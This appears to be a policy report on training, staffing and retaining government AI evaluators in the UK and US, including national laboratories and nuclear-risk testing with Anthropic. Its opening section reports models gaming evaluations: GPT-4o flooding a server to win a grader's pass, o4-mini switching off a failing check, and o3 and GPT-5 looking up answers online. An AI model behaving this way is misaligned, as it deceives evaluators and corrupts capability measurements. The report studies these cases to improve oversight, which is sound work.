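The clearest example came from CVE-Bench, which tests whether a model can exploit known software flaws. In one task, GPT-4o had to write a request that would send a server into an endless loop. Instead, it sent endless random data until the server stopped responding, and the automatic grader counted this as a pass. That result doesn't show that the model can exploit the flaw, though a real attacker might be just as satisfied with it. To reject the pass, an evaluator has to understand what the score is supposed to measure.

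The center's version of the test had only 15 tasks, and more than one model found a loophole in at least three of them. Each task is worth 6.7 percentage points, so a model that passed those three tasks only through loopholes would score 20 points too high. CAISI didn't publish corrected scores.

Cheating had less effect on larger tests. In five of 498 software repair tasks, o4-mini passed without properly fixing the problem. In one, it was supposed to correct a bug that made a check in the code fail, but it switched the check off instead. The five false passes add one percentage point to the score, well within the margin of error.

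Evaluators can also create these problems themselves. CAISI gave agents internet access during the software tests so they could install the programs they needed, and o3 used it to look up how other people had fixed two of the bugs. In a separate hacking test, staff accidentally left an answer in a file the agents could open. A trainee who finds a mistake like this in their own work will probably check for it next time.

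Other cases are harder to classify. Claude Opus 4 looked at later changes to the software it was repairing, but CAISI found no case where it viewed the official fix for its task. Someone still has to decide whether seeing those changes gave it an unfair advantage.

CAISI notes that reading every transcript by hand can take too long, while spot checks may miss rare cheating. Its AI tool reduces the reading but makes mistakes, so staff need enough experience to correct them. A trainee who reads only the passages the tool flags may take longer to gain that experience, because they rarely see ordinary successes and failures.

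### What each level of model access teaches

Trainees can practice only on the models they have access to. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) divides access into three levels. With black-box access, evaluators send the model prompts and examine its answers and sometimes its written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internal workings, and white-box access gives a full view. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds "outside-the-box" access to company information, such as training data and logs.

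Both works discuss "helpful-only" models, which don't refuse dangerous requests, but one lists them under black-box access and the other under outside-the-box access. Because these labels can be confusing, the table below describes what an evaluator can do in each case.

| Access | What the evaluator can do | What a trainee can learn |
|---|---|---|
| Public interface | Test the released model with its safeguards on | Task design, basic elicitation, reading transcripts |
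| Early access | Test a model before release | Working to a deadline on a model that few outsiders have seen |
| Safeguards removed | Test a version that doesn't refuse, with filters switched off | Telling refusal from inability |
| Further training and partial internals | Train the model on new data and see how likely it was to give other answers | Stronger elicitation, and how close a failed answer came |
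| Full internals | Examine the model's weights and internal activity | Looking for the causes of its behavior |
| Company information | See training data, code, logs and the developer's own test results | Checking whether the model saw the test questions in training |

Removing safeguards matters most when testing for dangerous abilities. If the public version of a model refuses every question about making a pathogen, the trainee learns something about its safeguards but almost nothing about its knowledge of biology, and could easily mistake the refusals for a lack of knowledge.

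Open-weight models let trainees practice training a model further and studying its internals without asking a developer. Much of this practice should carry over to closed models, since the best open models trail them by only a few months in hacking ability. But trainees can't learn from it how to use the records of a closed-model developer, or how to negotiate for a more useful version of a model as its release date approaches.

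AISI says its staff have "priority access to top models". Neither that statement nor *Expression of Interest*, AISI's open call for applicants to its Red Team, specifies whether its pre-release access includes versions without safeguards or the models' internals. The American center's July 2026 advertisement does not specify any level of access.

According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, outsiders' access to model internals and company information is "highly limited" and depends on what developers choose to allow. Government evaluators may therefore have little chance to practice some of the more advanced methods on the best closed models. People who have worked for a developer are more likely to arrive with that experience.

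### Evidence from job advertisements

For the lower of the two pay bands in its July advertisement, CAISI required one year of specialized experience, for example in technical AI research or building software systems. A degree couldn't substitute for experience, but applicants didn't need to have tested a model before. The year had to be at a fairly senior level, so most people who met the requirement had probably worked for more than a year. Applicants for the higher band needed a year of more advanced work that included leading technical teams.

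The center told applicants in a job advertisement that they would take projects "from problem definition through delivery" at a rapid pace. It apparently expects a good engineer to become productive quickly, though the advertisement shows only what the center hopes for.

UK AISI advertised its misuse red-team posts at levels from junior to principal. It wanted people with hands-on research experience with large language models and a record of publishing at leading conferences, though it didn't expect any applicant to meet every requirement. Staff get five days a year for learning and development, and the advertisement mentions no training course for new evaluators. AISI seems to hire people who already have most of the skills and let them learn the rest on the job.

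The institute's age is better evidence on training time. It opened in 2023, so by June 2026, when it had more than 100 technical staff, nobody could have worked there much longer than three years. If evaluators needed five years of practice inside a government institute to become useful, as bomb designers did in their laboratories, UK AISI would not yet have any useful ones. Senior recruits from OpenAI and Google DeepMind helped it, so its record doesn't show how fast a team could learn without them.

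Qualification periods for nuclear inspectors, drug reviewers and aviation certifiers are a poor guide to how long it takes to train an AI evaluator, even though these specialists, unlike bomb designers, also judge products made by private companies. The periods largely measure how long someone takes to learn established procedures and show that they can apply them. They could be too long for AI evaluators, who have less regulatory law to learn, or too short, because AI evaluators often have to invent a test before they can run it. Reactors and aircraft also stay in service for decades, so lengthy training remains useful for longer than it would in AI.

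UK AISI and CAISI mention no professional qualification for evaluators in their job advertisements. Performance is only one of several things CAISI may consider at the end of a new employee's trial year, so passing the trial doesn't show that someone can test a model without supervision.

### Years or months?

Some people say evaluators take years to train, and others say a good machine-learning engineer can adapt in months. Both may be right, because they start counting at different points. The engineer has already spent years learning to program, run experiments and find out why a model isn't working, so a government that hires one has to wait only for the last part of the training.

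Whether that last part takes months depends on how much of the engineer's judgment carries over. Skill at elicitation probably carries over well, since companies also want to get the best from their models. Suspicion of good results may carry over less well, because an engineer improving a product usually welcomes a higher score, while an evaluator has to check whether the score reflects the model's actual ability.

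People who are talented in one field don't necessarily have good judgment in another. The physicists who designed the first atomic bomb struggled with implosion, in which explosives squeeze the bomb's core, because it required knowledge of how fluids move. Their early work was "too formal and mathematical", according to the history that MacKenzie cites. Much of the practical understanding came from Geoffrey Taylor, a highly experienced British specialist in the subject. A machine-learning engineer who writes a biology test alone could have a similar problem and produce tidy questions that are irrelevant to making a weapon.

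An institute could settle some of this by giving recruits a mix of old transcripts, some in which senior staff had already confirmed cheating and others in which the model passed honestly. It could then count how many of each the recruits identified correctly. Repeating the exercise every month would show when they came close to the senior staff's accuracy. CAISI already has suitable transcripts, but neither it nor UK AISI appears to have published results from such an exercise. The exercise would measure only how well recruits spot cheating. Their skill at judging low scores is harder to measure, because often nobody knows what the model could have done in a better test.

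### Training time by background

The estimates below are guesses for planning, based on the skills each recruit lacks. They assume recruits can use suitable models and work with an experienced evaluator. An independent evaluator here is someone who can take a test from the first idea to a finished report and recognize when to ask for help. By Lionel Tarassenko's count, a new generation of models arrives about every four months. It seems sensible for a trainee to complete one evaluation and then check whether the method still works on the next generation, so even a well-prepared recruit probably needs four to eight months.

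| Background | Main skills to learn | Useful with supervision | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced machine-learning engineer | Choosing threats, designing tests, judging failures | 1–2 months | 4–8 months |
| Cybersecurity expert who can program | Elicitation, statistics, how models behave | A few weeks | 6–9 months |
| Biology expert with little programming | Programming, statistics, elicitation | A few weeks | 12–18 months |
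| New graduate in a technical subject | Most of the practical skills | 3–6 months | 12–24 months |

Machine-learning engineers can start by improving the testing software, which is close to their old work. They also have to learn about the threat to become evaluators. An engineer who knows nothing about hacking might build a task that looks difficult but that any attacker could skip with a freely available tool. The lower end of the estimate is more realistic for someone who has already worked on evaluations or safeguards at a company.

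Cybersecurity experts have an easier start, because many of them can program and already think about how someone might get around a rule. They could recognize the flooding attack on CVE-Bench as a common way to take a server offline. But without experience of AI models, they may stop testing a model on a hacking task too soon, when a different prompt or tool would have let it finish.

Biologists can be useful long before they can run an evaluation alone, and many will never need to. In their first weeks they can write realistic questions and judge whether an answer would help someone in a laboratory, while an engineer runs the tests. Los Alamos, which designed the first atomic bombs, similarly hired an entomologist and other biologists to help study tiny samples of plutonium because they were good at handling small things.

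LawAI recommends that agencies keep lists of employees who combine AI skills with biology or cybersecurity. These employees save time because they can spot mistakes that a specialist in only one field might miss. For example, a model's laboratory instructions may omit a vital step only because the answer hit a length limit. An engineer may not notice the omission, and a biologist may not realize what caused it.

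Graduates take the longest to train and need the most help from experienced staff, so they are a poor choice for a team that needs results this year. A graduate who becomes independent after 18 months would do only six months of independent work on a two-year appointment, but 30 months if the government kept them for four years. UK AISI hires junior staff, which suggests it considers some of this training worthwhile.

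None of these estimates covers the time it takes to become a senior evaluator, who decides whether the team's conclusions are sound. That probably takes years, even for a strong engineer, because it requires seeing many tests fail for different reasons. The bomb designers MacKenzie studied treated this judgment as partly collective, and younger staff took their results to senior colleagues for review. A testing team can do the same, so most members can do useful work without reaching that level.

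### How quickly skills date

LawAI argues that AI changes so fast that the most current expertise usually belongs to people working with the newest systems, most of whom are outside government. For example, when CAISI looked for cheating by AI models, the only ones it caught finding answers to hacking tasks online were o3 and GPT-5, which were newer and more capable than most of the others it examined. An evaluator who had worked only with older models would have had less reason to check for this.

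Knowledge of a particular test can become outdated even faster. CVE-Bench has a new version that closes several loopholes, so remembering exactly how models exploited the old one is now less useful. The habit of asking how a model passed should stay useful much longer. In one CAISI comparison, all 14 models tried at least once to guess the answer to a hacking puzzle without solving it. None succeeded, but an experienced evaluator would remember those attempts when designing a test with answers that are easier to guess.

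AI evaluators have plenty of opportunities to practice, but old results soon become a poor guide to what the latest models can do. Nuclear weapons designers have the opposite problem. Gusterson (2005) describes American laboratories trying to train new scientists to maintain weapons they could no longer test. Test results from the 1950s and 1960s were still valuable, but newcomers couldn't learn to interpret them as their predecessors had, by conducting tests.

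An evaluator who spends a year away from testing would return to models about three generations newer. They would probably need a month or two to catch up, much less time than a beginner would, because they would still know how tests go wrong. Senior evaluators can lose touch without leaving if managing takes up all their time. An institute that wants to rely on their judgment has to let them keep running tests.

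## Turnover and the loss of trained staff

A government that has trained its evaluators must also replace the ones who leave. The size of a stable team equals the number of people it hires each year multiplied by the average number of years they stay. If a team hires 50 people a year and they stay two years on average, it can keep 100 posts filled. If they stayed four years, it would need only 25 recruits a year to fill the same posts.

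Subtracting training time from each stay widens the difference. The table assumes a team of 100 in which every recruit takes six months to learn to work independently.

| Average stay | Hires a year | Still learning | Independent | Hires a year to keep 100 independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 100 | 50 | 50 | 200 |
| 2 years | 50 | 25 | 75 | 67 |
| 4 years | 25 | 12 or 13 | 87 or 88 | 29 |

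At IFP's rate of $350,000 per employee per year, six months of learning costs about $175,000 per recruit. The two-year team spends $8.75 million a year on this learning, and the four-year team spends half as much. An agency could pay each of its 100 evaluators up to about $44,000 more a year and break even if the raise persuaded them to stay four years instead of two. The actual break-even raise is lower because trainees do some useful work. The American center could hardly offer such a raise, since the average salary in IFP's estimate is already within $2,200 of the normal federal ceiling.

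A team whose members stay only a short time also shrinks faster when it can't hire. During the 268-day federal hiring freeze of 2025, a team of 100 that normally lost 50 people a year would have shrunk by about 37. If its members stayed four years on average, it would have lost about 18.

### Federal departures since January 2025

Federal News Network reported that nearly 20,000 IT workers left the federal government between January 2025 and June 2026. New hires reduced the net loss to about 16,700. Agencies therefore hired roughly one IT worker for every six who left, though President Trump's February 2025 plan would have allowed one for every four.

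Most of these people ran or built the government's own systems, so the figure is a poor measure of how many evaluators left. How they left matters more for a new field such as AI testing. Besides making mass layoffs and paying staff who resigned, the government fired many probationary employees, who are usually recent recruits. An agency that fires people in their first year has already paid to recruit and train them but has had little work from them.

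Some of the losses were in offices whose work is close to AI security. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects civilian government networks, has lost about a third of its workforce since January 2025, according to Reuters figures in Entrevue's *United States* (2026). The Defense Department lost more technology staff in 2025 than any other agency.

The administration also closed whole teams. In March 2025 the General Services Administration shut down 18F, a group of engineers and designers who built software for other agencies. The US Digital Service continued under a new name, but the administration ended one of its projects, Direct File, a website for filing tax returns that had opened a year earlier. Closing a team can destroy more knowledge than the same number of departures spread across an agency, because nobody is left to explain the work to newcomers.

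The Department of Homeland Security recruited roughly 50 specialists into an AI Corps in 2024. Many were probably still in their trial periods, and so easy to fire, when the government began cutting probationary staff, but there is no reliable account of how many still work at the department.

### Changes at the American testing center

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at Anthropic and OpenAI, to direct the center, then replaced him within days. A department official's only explanation was that the department had decided to go in a different direction, according to *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026). Mitchell's sources say Burns was still going through onboarding, but Transformer reports that the White House removed him four days into the job.

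MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* cites a Washington Post report, based on unnamed sources, that the White House removed Burns after realizing he had worked for Anthropic. The company was in a dispute with the administration at the time because it had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology. Anthropic is one of the few places where people learn to test frontier models. If the report is right, its former staff now have reason to doubt that a government job would last.

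Burns's successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. He resigned in July after three months, as the Commerce Department confirmed in Axios' *Scoop* (2026). A department official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary, though its April statement had called Fall the center's next director without mentioning a time limit. Arvind Raman, who had become director of NIST three weeks earlier, took over as acting head. The department expected to name a permanent director "in the coming weeks", but almost four months later, on November 8, the Associated Press reported that the center still did not have one.

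The center also stopped publishing its assessments of AI models, though it kept testing models internally. Officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told it in June to halt publication while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to people familiar with the matter cited in Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. Asked about the change, a White House spokeswoman didn't deny it and said that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda and that Cairncross was doing excellent work.

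Officials might want less published because detailed findings about what a model can attack could help attackers. The executive order tells the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA to develop a classified process for measuring models' cyber abilities, and lets the NSA's director decide when to share results with developers and researchers. Republican senator Ted Budd accepted the need for the NSA's expertise but asked the White House on June 30 to let the center publish where possible. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) credits the center's earlier reports with warning American businesses about security flaws in DeepSeek's models.

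It is unclear whether the halt was total. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* reported in July that the center had published assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. It did not give publication dates, so both assessments may predate the instruction.

The evidence that the center's staff answer to the White House is also indirect. In October a White House official told The Information, a technology news site, that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the center to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays the report. The three would answer to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, whom Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had invited in about April to help manage the center. In November two unnamed former officials told the Associated Press that the center's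 officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't answer the Associated Press's specific questions about the center.

If the center still has slightly over 20 staff, moving three of them would take about one in seven, although their knowledge would stay in government. The White House official said that problems coordinating with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the center's leaders closer to decision-making. This argument has some merit, since the center's tests seem to have had little influence on the export controls imposed on Anthropic's models earlier in the year. Critics worry that officials could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the AI industry. The new arrangement hasn't brought stability, since Cairncross, one of the two people the staff were supposed to report to, lost his post in November, according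 to Hindustan Times' *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*.

None of this measures how many evaluators have left. The Associated Press mentions departures without giving a number, and in July the center still employed Paul Christiano, a prominent safety researcher who once led model alignment work at OpenAI. But researchers who took a pay cut to publish and influence decisions may now see less reason to stay.

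### Turnover in Britain

No turnover figure is available for UK AISI or a comparable British technical team. The institute grew to more than 100 technical staff in under three years, but it could have done so by hiring 100 people and keeping them all or by hiring 150 and losing 50. To calculate turnover, the institute would have to publish its average headcount and the number of technical staff who left each year.

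The institute has also lost its chief scientist and research director, and in September 2025 it got an interim director who had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. Someone from GCHQ would have known the government's security work well, so a change of leadership doesn't always mean a loss of relevant experience.

UK AISI had no open technical roles in November 2026, which would matter more if it lasted. If the institute had 100 staff who stayed two years on average, it would lose about four people a month. After six months without hiring, it would have about 75.

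### Current skills or institutional memory

Kupor, OPM's director, wants technologists to come for two years and then feel free to leave. He told a conference in June that lifelong employment no longer exists in any organization, and that a decades-long career is the "worst pitch" he has heard for people under 30, who make up only 7 percent of the federal workforce. On this view, the government gets people with recent experience who would not have signed up for longer. The argument is stronger for AI testing than for most government work, because testing methods go out of date quickly.

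Kupor also says the government has outsourced too much technical work and should bring critical functions back in-house. The government spends about $750 billion a year on contractors, compared with about $300 billion on its full-time staff. That aim conflicts with his two-year offer, because an agency whose experts keep leaving may have to depend on contractors who remember how its systems work.

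A testing team's institutional memory includes why colleagues dropped a task, which scores they distrusted and what a developer promised when it last gave access to a model. Staff can write much of this down, but they are less likely to record what they do without thinking, as the laser builders Collins studied found. IFP expects a set of tests to last many years, but if everyone left after two years, nobody who built the set would still be there in its third year.

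A team can keep some people longer than others. Suppose it hires 50 people a year, of whom 40 stay for one year and ten stay for six. The average stay is still two years, so the team still has 100 members, and with six months of training each, 75 of them are independent. But 40 members now have more than two years' experience, compared with none if everyone leaves at exactly two years. The 40 people who join each year for one year bring recent outside knowledge. It is hard, though, to persuade ten good people a year to stay for six years, because they are probably the ones AI companies most want to hire.

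### What could reduce the losses

Fixed terms make departures easier to plan for. If a manager starts recruiting only when someone leaves, and hiring takes the federal average of 101 days, a post with two-year stays is empty for about an eighth of the time. A manager who knows the leaving date can have a successor in place beforehand. Two months of overlap would cost about $58,000 per post at IFP's rate and would let the successor work alongside the person leaving. But a term doesn't stop anyone from leaving early, and it protects a director only if the law also limits the grounds for dismissal.

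The American center's present duties aren't written into law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, the House bill that would authorize $20 million a year, would change that, giving the center a legal basis that a commerce secretary couldn't remove alone. It would also order a study of whether to move the center out of NIST. Transformer expects the added stability to help with recruitment. That is plausible for people deciding whether to leave a secure job, but Congress established CISA by law in 2018, and CISA has still lost a third of its staff and gone nearly 22 months without a Senate-confirmed director. A law that only established the center wouldn't have kept Burns in his job or the reports available. To do that, Congress would have to give the director a protected term and require publication, with an exception for dangerous details. Presidents of either party might resist such limits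 on their control.

Alumni networks are the cheapest remedy and the least tested. A team of 100 whose members stay for two years loses 50 evaluators a year, so after four years it has twice as many alumni as staff. Some could answer their successors' questions about old tests, or return for a second term with far less to learn than a new recruit. The agency would have to stay in touch with them and record what each one worked on. Alumni who join AI companies will have the most current skills, but conflicts of interest would limit what they could do for the agency.

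## National laboratories and federally funded research centers

Governments can also get evaluators from research organizations that they fund but don't run. In the United States, most of these are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). A federal agency sponsors each one under a long-term agreement, and a university, nonprofit or company operates it and employs the staff. These employees aren't civil servants, so the $197,200 federal pay ceiling doesn't apply to them, and the 2025 freeze on federal civilian hiring didn't directly stop the operators from recruiting.

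### How they differ from an agency

An FFRDC works more closely with its sponsoring agency than an ordinary contractor does. It can get access to sensitive government data, and in return it accepts limits on working for anyone else. Sponsoring agreements usually last about five years, but agencies often keep renewing them for decades, so a team can stay in place under several agency directors.

The Energy Department has 17 national laboratories, and all but one are federally funded research and development centers (FFRDCs). They do scientific research with supercomputers and other large facilities. Three of them (Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia) design and maintain nuclear weapons for the National Nuclear Security Administration, which is part of the department. RAND and MITRE are nonprofits that each operate several FFRDCs for other agencies. RAND's centers mostly study policy,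 while MITRE's give agencies engineering advice. RAND also does privately funded research, so not all of its studies are for the government.

The laboratories employ more than 40,000 scientists, engineers and researchers, according to the *Department of Energy AI Act*, a 2024 U.S. Senate bill. Few of them specialize in AI security. LawAI describes the government's AI teams, including those at the laboratories, as typically small and overextended. No count is available of laboratory staff who can test a frontier model. If only one in a thousand could, there would be about 40, roughly twice the American testing center's whole staff in late 2025, according to an unconfirmed count.

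Salary figures for these specialists aren't available either, so it is unclear how much of the pay gap with AI companies a laboratory can close. If its budget allows, a laboratory can pay an evaluator $250,000 without asking OPM for an exception, but it can't offer company shares.

### Testing models for nuclear risks

An AI company can't fully test its own model for nuclear risks because much of weapons design is secret. In April 2024 Anthropic began working with NNSA, whose experts probed Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet to see whether people could misuse them to develop weapons. The testing took place in a top secret environment, which Anthropic believed was a first for a frontier model, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024).

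After a year of tests, NNSA gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from ordinary ones about nuclear energy, medicine or policy. NNSA prepared the list at a classification level that allowed the agency to share it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts conversations into the two groups, and announced the classifier in August 2025.

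To test the classifier, Anthropic wrote artificial conversations and NNSA checked whether it had labeled them correctly. This avoided showing NNSA real users' conversations or showing Anthropic classified information. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports more than 300 test prompts.

The classifier caught 94.8 percent of the concerning prompts, wrongly flagged none of the benign ones, and labeled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. Those figures imply that about 73 percent of the prompts were concerning, so a set of 300 would have included only about 80 benign ones. Even with no false alarms on 80 benign prompts, the true false alarm rate could still be almost 4 percent. A rate that high would be a problem in ordinary use, where nearly all conversations are harmless.

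Anthropic found false alarms once it ran the classifier on real conversations. While the Middle East was in the news, the classifier flagged people who were only discussing current events. A second tool, which reviews several flagged conversations together, classified those conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own red-teamers, who didn't know it was running.

Anthropic published the classifier's scores but not the results of NNSA's tests of the models, and those results are probably classified. Outsiders can therefore judge the classifier that came out of this work, but not the tests themselves or how much Claude knew about nuclear weapons.

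In August 2025 Los Alamos began running OpenAI's models on its Venado supercomputer, on a classified network that researchers from all three weapons laboratories share, according to NNSA (2025). The researchers use the models for national security research, not to test whether the models are dangerous. But the arrangement shows that a company will let a laboratory run its closed models on government machines, which would help with tests that involve secrets.

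### Who tests for which threat

The Department of Energy's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2024) divides the testing between the Energy and Commerce departments. The table shows what each agreed to do.

| Threat | Unclassified tests | Classified tests |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear and radiological | Energy leads | Energy leads |
| Chemical and biological | Commerce leads, Energy also tests | Energy |
| Cyber, autonomy and loss of control | Commerce leads | Not assigned |

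The 2026 executive order has since filled part of the last gap by providing for classified cyber tests. The memorandum is not legally binding and is due to run until August 2029, though either department can leave with 30 days' notice.

In November 2024 the American center set up the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which it chairs. The first members were the departments of Energy, Defense and Homeland Security, the National Institutes of Health and ten national laboratories. They were to develop new tests, assess risks jointly and red-team models, according to the Department of Energy's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Establishes New U.S. Government Taskforce* (2024).

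The task force was still active in May 2026, when the center announced new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that evaluators from across government may take part in the center's tests and regularly give feedback through the TRAINS task force. Developers often supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards or none. The three companies join OpenAI and Anthropic, which had renegotiated older agreements, so five leading American developers now give the center early access to their models, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*.

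By then the center had completed more than 40 evaluations, but NIST didn't say how many involved a national laboratory, and it is unclear how many used secret information. Nextgov's *Commerce AI center will evaluate Google Deepmind, Microsoft and xAI models* (2026) reports that the center will test the models in classified environments, while NIST says only that the agreements "support" such testing. Transformer reported that later that month the Commerce Department removed, without explanation, the section of its website about the three agreements.

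The laboratories' chemical and biological tests are even harder to assess. The Energy Department agreed to run them before and after a model's release, but it doesn't appear to have published any scores from them.

### What RAND and MITRE have done

RAND and MITRE have published more, because some of their work doesn't rely on secret information. In a January 2024 study, RAND had small teams plan a biological attack, some using a language model and the internet and others using only the internet. Experts scored the plans and found no statistically significant difference in workability between the two groups' plans. The models dated from 2023, so the result is a poor guide to what current models can do, but a government could repeat the study with each new generation.

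In 2025, MITRE researchers published OCCULT, a set of cyber tests. DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model, correctly answered more than 90 percent of the multiple-choice questions about attack methods. That score shows knowledge of hacking but does not establish that the model can break into a network.

MITRE runs two AI centers with NIST. According to NIST, one is developing AI agents to help factories make more drones, and the other is developing agents that detect cyberattacks on power grids and other infrastructure and repair the damage. Much of MITRE's AI work is, like these projects, unrelated to evaluating frontier models. An agency that wants MITRE to test models would have to ask for different people from those building these tools.

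### From a request to a finished test

Suppose the American center wants Lawrence Livermore to find out whether a new closed model helps people make chemical weapons. Six things have to happen, some of them at the same time:

1. Sponsorship. The center asks the Energy Department, because laboratory staff work on AI tests at its direction or NNSA's.
2. Money. The 2024 memorandum transfers no funds and leaves each department to pay its own costs. If Energy won't pay for Livermore's time, Commerce needs a separate agreement to send the money.
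3. Statement of work. The two departments and the laboratory settle what to test, by when and who may see the results. The task has to fit Livermore's operating contract.
4. Team. Livermore frees chemists and AI specialists from other projects and checks that they have the right clearances.
5. Access. Commerce leads negotiations with the developer, and government lawyers draw up any agreement needed to protect company secrets.
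6. Computing. Energy has promised its "best effort" to provide supercomputers or classified cloud systems, within its existing processes.

No measurements are available of how long this sequence takes. The paperwork can be slow even when everyone agrees. The memorandum's first and last signatures are dated a month apart, July 22 and August 22, 2024. President Biden's October 2024 memorandum on AI and national security gave the Energy Department 120 days to seek the ability to test models rapidly for nuclear risks, so officials expected building a new testing program to take months even at laboratories with the right experts.

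The estimates below are guesses for planning. They run from the request to the first day of testing.

| Starting point | Likely wait | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|
| Existing contract, with money, cleared staff and model access arranged | 1–3 weeks | Freeing staff and setting up the model |
| Existing contract, but no money or access agreement | 2–4 months | Approvals and legal negotiations |
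| New contract with a new organization | 6–18 months | Choosing a contractor and clearing its staff |

The last estimate is long partly because a contractor's Top Secret clearance takes 243 days on average. LawAI also warns that new contracts with several companies take a long time to set up, even the kind that set terms in advance and let an agency order work later. These contracts are useful in an emergency only if agencies sign them beforehand.

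The difference between the first two rows matters because the 2026 executive order asks developers to give the government up to 30 days with the most capable models before trusted partners get them. A laboratory with everything arranged could finish at least a short test in that time, but one that still needed money and an access agreement would probably not have started.

In August 2026 the Energy Department announced new operating directives for its laboratories (*Energy Department Modernizes National Laboratory Operations*, 2026). It is too early to know whether these will help work start sooner.

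### What the laboratories do well, and what gets in the way

The laboratories' greatest advantage is their knowledge of weapons. A testing center can hire a good AI engineer and have them working independently within a year, but a newcomer to nuclear weapons design needs about five years, according to an estimate MacKenzie and Spinardi reported. It makes more sense to bring the AI models to the laboratories' weapons experts than to train new experts in the Commerce Department.

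Secure buildings and computers also save time, since an agency without them would have to build or borrow them before running a classified test. Evaluators can use the laboratories' supercomputers, which included four of the world's ten fastest when the 2024 memorandum was written, to run or further train open-weight models. The machines are less useful for testing closed models, which usually stay on their developers' servers, though Los Alamos's arrangement with OpenAI is an exception.

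The laboratories also have other uses for their AI specialists. Under the Genesis Mission, which President Trump started in November 2025, the Energy Department is trying to use AI to double the productivity of American research within ten years. In March 2026 it offered $293 million to teams working on 26 scientific and technical problems, according to Edwards (2026), in *CESER, Lawrence Livermore National Lab Unveil AI Cybersecurity Testbed*. That offer is 29 times the American testing center's annual appropriation. A laboratory director with a good AI researcher to spare will find more money for building AI tools than for testing someone else's model.

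Some of the laboratories' AI testing serves a different purpose from frontier evaluation. Livermore's Mjölnir testbed, which opened in April 2026, lets power companies and others upload a model and measure how easily an attacker can manipulate it or make it leak information, according to FedScoop's *DOE launches AI testbed to evaluate models for energy operations*. The results help grid operators choose between products but don't show whether a model could help someone attack the grid. Staff who run the testbed may still learn skills that carry over to frontier evaluation.

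The department is also a customer and partner of the companies it might have to judge. In December 2025 it signed Genesis agreements with 24 organizations, including Google and Microsoft. Three laboratories are trying out Anthropic's Claude for programming, and the department's chief information officer, Dawn Zimmer, told FedScoop that "everybody wants it" (*Energy IT shop not interested in Grok, Perplexity*). Trump had ordered agencies to phase out Anthropic's products, but a court paused the phase-out. Using models every day is good practice for evaluators, but a laboratory that depends on a company's model has a reason to avoid a dispute with that company.

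Secrecy limits what others can learn from the tests. Under the memorandum, Commerce staff can hear classified results only if they have clearances and a need to know. A developer's engineers may learn that an answer was dangerous but not why, which makes the model harder to fix. NNSA's list for Anthropic is a good way around this problem, but it took a year of testing to produce.

### Defense research centers as outside assessors

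The executive order lets the NSA's director both set the standard for the most capable cyber models and decide which models meet it. In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (October 2026), Mingyan Liu proposes that the Department of War appoint FFRDCs to check the evaluations, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. Her candidates include a MITRE center, MIT's Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute.

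Liu argues that these centers have no stake in the result because they don't rely on money from AI developers. They already have contracts, secure buildings and technical staff, so she considers the extra cost manageable. Using them would avoid the wait for a new contract, but checking a result could still take up much of the 30 days.

The centers are more independent of the companies than of the government. They already work with the agencies whose judgment they would check, and they get much of their funding from the Department of War, which includes the NSA. Their assessors might catch a technical mistake but hesitate to say publicly that the NSA had set the wrong standard. Having a different department pay for the review would reduce this problem.

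### Energy or Commerce?

Some members of Congress want the Energy Department to run frontier testing itself. The 2024 Department of Energy AI Act would have required the department to evaluate AI risks as part of a wider program costing $2.4 billion a year for five years, according to the bill's entry in AGORA, a database of AI laws. The bill did not become law.

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, went further in September 2025 with the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. Their bill would require testing of any system trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data and model weights on request, and could not release a system without complying. Violators would be fined at least $1 million a day.

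The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up the program, less than the 101 days the government takes on average to fill one post, so it would have to start with laboratory staff. The bill gives the department no new hiring authority and specifies no amount of funding, even though the testers would need to match sophisticated attackers. Within 360 days, the department would also have to recommend to Congress a permanent system of oversight. The program would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

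The bill had not moved beyond its first committee by June 2026, according to Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*. When the senators introduced it, the White House was warning that regulation could slow innovation and weaken the United States against China, as Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) reported.

Senators Todd Young, a Republican, and Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, prefer the Commerce Department. Their *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026) would write the testing center into law but keep its work voluntary and give it no new enforcement power. Commerce and Energy would have a year to set up a joint testing program, which could use classified facilities at the national laboratories. The bill would let only the center and the company itself see a company's confidential material. Congress should clarify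 that clause, because a strict reading could stop laboratory staff from seeing what they need for a joint test.

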